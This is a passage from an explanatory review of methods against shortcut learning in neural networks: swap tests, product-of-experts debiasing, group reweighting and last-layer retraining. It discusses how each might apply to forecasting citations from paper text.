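Elazar and colleagues used their swap test to create training data. For each MNLI pair labelled entailment or contradiction, they added a copy with a random premise and the label "neutral". If the three labels are equally common, this makes the training set about two thirds larger, but the new pairs don't need labelling by hand. The attentiveness of T5-large, meaning how often its prediction changed after a swap, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

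The improvement may look larger than it is because the model trained on the same kind of sentence pair used in the test. T5-large may have learned to answer "neutral" whenever the two sentences share few words. Hand-edited premises, which stay close to the original wording, would be a harder test.

Elazar and colleagues also put swapped examples in GPT-3's prompt, with less success:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
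|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary examples | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Nine ordinary examples plus swapped ones | 66.4 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary examples, half of them neutral | 78.1 | 69.3 |

The last row controls for the fact that adding swapped examples also makes "neutral" more common in the prompt. More neutral examples alone didn't lower accuracy. The swapped pairs may have led GPT-3 to answer "neutral" too often, which would explain both the lower accuracy and the higher attentiveness.

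For citation forecasts, which have no neutral label, researchers could replace a paper's abstract with another paper's and keep the original paper's citation rate as the label. An unreliable abstract should make the network rely on the body more than a hidden one would. But the network would also learn to discount information in real abstracts that helps predict citations.

### Subtracting a biased model's prediction

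In gradient starvation, a network learns little from other features once one cue explains the labels. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use this effect to steer a network away from a known cue. They first train a biased model that can use only that cue. For questions about pictures, the biased model receives only the type of question, such as "What color is".

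They then train the main model together with the biased one, whose parameters no longer change. If the main model gives label j a probability of pⱼ and the biased model gives it bⱼ, the combined probability is

p̂ⱼ = pⱼbⱼ / Σₖ pₖbₖ

In a product of experts, training adjusts the main model so that its probabilities are accurate when combined with those of another model. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone.

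For example, suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model starts with a probability of one third for each label, so the combined probabilities equal the biased model's. If contradiction is correct, the gradient pushes up the main model's score for it with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If entailment is correct, the strength is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The gradient is therefore 4.5 times as strong for the exception as for the example that fits the cue.

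The formula assumes that, for a given label, the cue is independent of the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues tested a case where this is false by adding two tokens to MNLI hypotheses. The first usually indicated the correct label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was random, the main model should have given the label that token indicated a probability of about 33%. It gave 22.5%, because it had learned to cancel out the biased model's expected mistakes.

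To fix this, they let the main model decide how much to trust the biased one on each example, by raising bⱼ to a learned power. On real tasks the model often set this power close to zero and ignored the biased model, so they added a penalty to discourage that. They also tried simply giving each training example a weight of 1 minus the probability that the biased model assigned to the right answer. These are scores on tests where the cue is misleading:

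| Test | Ordinary training | Weighted examples | Product of experts | Learned power with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures (VQA-CP) | 39.2 | 40.1 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
| Inference (HANS, with BERT) | 62.4 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Reading comprehension (Adversarial SQuAD) | 42.5 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 51.8 |

No method was best on all three. The results in the last column are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the penalty strength on the test sets.

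Using an abstract-only model as the biased model would be risky for citation forecasting. Much of what it can predict comes from content that is also in the body, and learning this shared content would do little to reduce the main model's training loss. The main model might then forecast badly when used alone, even with the complete paper as input. Clark and colleagues raise the related concern that their method in effect reduces the training data, because the main model no longer has to solve the examples that the biased model handles well.

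### Reweighting by group

If researchers know which examples contradict a cue, they can give those examples more weight in training. If a cue agrees with the label in 950 training papers and conflicts with it in 50, giving each conflicting paper 19 times the weight makes the two groups equally important, and the cue no longer helps to reduce the loss. Repeating the conflicting papers has the same effect. Discarding most of the other papers achieves a similar balance but leaves less training data. A more elaborate method, Group DRO, keeps raising the weight of whichever group the network currently does worst on.

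These methods need a group label for every training example, which records the state of the cue as well as the right answer. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared them with more complex alternatives that also need labels for the cue. In one test, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays. In 95% of the training images, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis. The researchers then reversed this link in the test images and measured AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

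| Training method | AUC with the link reversed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 |
| Repeating rare combinations | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 |
| Penalising distance correlation | 0.49 |
| Penalising distance correlation and repeating rare combinations | 0.85 |
| Penalising mutual information | 0.85 |

The two penalties discourage overlap between the features the network uses for the diagnosis and those it uses for the patient's sex. Repeating the rare combinations did almost as well as the best methods in this case. On eye scans with an artificial cue, repetition alone raised AUC from 0.74 to 0.90, but adding the distance-correlation penalty raised it to 0.98.

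The rebalanced X-ray network still contained information about the patient's sex. A simple classifier could identify it from the diagnostic features 67% of the time, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 50% by guessing. So a network can retain a cue without basing its predictions mainly on it.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network can also learn the intended feature but make little use of it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%, but its worst accuracy rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

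They therefore kept the trained network and replaced only its last layer, which turns features into a prediction. They fitted the new layer on a small set of images in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. Once the features have been computed, fitting the layer takes minutes on a single GPU, even with 1.2 million images. Group DRO requires training the whole network several times to find good settings.

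Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods by their accuracy on the worst group (%):

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Balanced subset | Training and validation data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | not reported |
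| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

Last-layer retraining did about as well as Group DRO while using far fewer group labels, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiments on joined images and could usually recover the harder half of the image from the network's features, except in the hardest case, where that half was a CIFAR photograph and the digit in the other half matched the label in every training image. Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on some biases. It raised the share of an ImageNet network's decisions based on shape rather than texture from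 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on images without useful texture raised it to 81.4%.

ForeCite is well suited to this method because its last layer is linear. Researchers could freeze the language model and refit the last layer on papers whose citation rates an abstract-only model forecasts badly. But some of those papers will have unusual citation rates because of luck, so they would be noisier training data than images of birds on the wrong background.

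### Unknown and overlapping shortcuts

Just Train Twice tries to find the exceptions without group labels. It trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. But it still uses group labels in the validation data to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all such methods do. Someone therefore has to suspect the cue already, which is unlikely for some cues. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), for example, studies traces in photographs that reveal which camera took them but that people wouldn't normally notice.

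Several shortcuts at once are harder to handle because each added cue multiplies the number of groups. Ten yes-or-no cues and two labels give 2,048 groups, many of which would contain no examples. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and it also records mentions of eight social groups. No method in the table got worst-group accuracy on CivilComments much above 70%, although this may be partly because toxicity is hard to judge.

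Shortcuts can also be related to one another or to legitimate features. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) studied penalties that discourage a network from using a known shortcut. In some cases where the shortcut was correlated with other variables, the penalties failed and the predictions followed the shortcut almost perfectly. Titles and abstracts are closely related, so a network that learns to avoid one might rely on the other instead.

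Section-wise dropout treats every section alike, so nobody has to identify the shortcut cue first. But it would do little to stop a network from relying on a cue that runs through the whole paper, such as writing style.

### When the abstract is the better choice

Removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on familiar data, so it is worthwhile only if the shortcut fails often enough. In a reading-comprehension test, Clark and colleagues' best method gained 9.3 points on passages with misleading sentences and lost 4.7 on ordinary ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than a third of the passages were misleading. For BERT on natural language inference, weighting the examples gained 6.8 points on HANS and lost 0.7 on MNLI, so it would improve overall accuracy if more than about 9% of examples were like those in HANS. These thresholds assume that all errors are equally serious.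 A hospital might accept lower average accuracy to avoid consistently missing one kind of patient.

An abstract-only model is also a sensible choice if its users will have only abstracts. Magal and colleagues' emotion-recognition experiment suggests that a model trained with inputs it will later lack can do much worse than one trained only on the inputs it will have, unless dropout during training prepares it for the missing ones.

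Sometimes the abstract contains most of the answer. *EpiLens* (2026) used a language model to extract facts from 214 epidemiology papers, first from the title and abstract alone and then with 15 random passages from the body added. For the geographical area studied, the model scored 0.807 from the title and abstract, and the passages added only 0.06. For whether the data were accessible, it scored 0.213, and the passages nearly doubled that score. For some facts, choosing relevant passages worked better than supplying the entire body, even though the body fit within the model's input limit.
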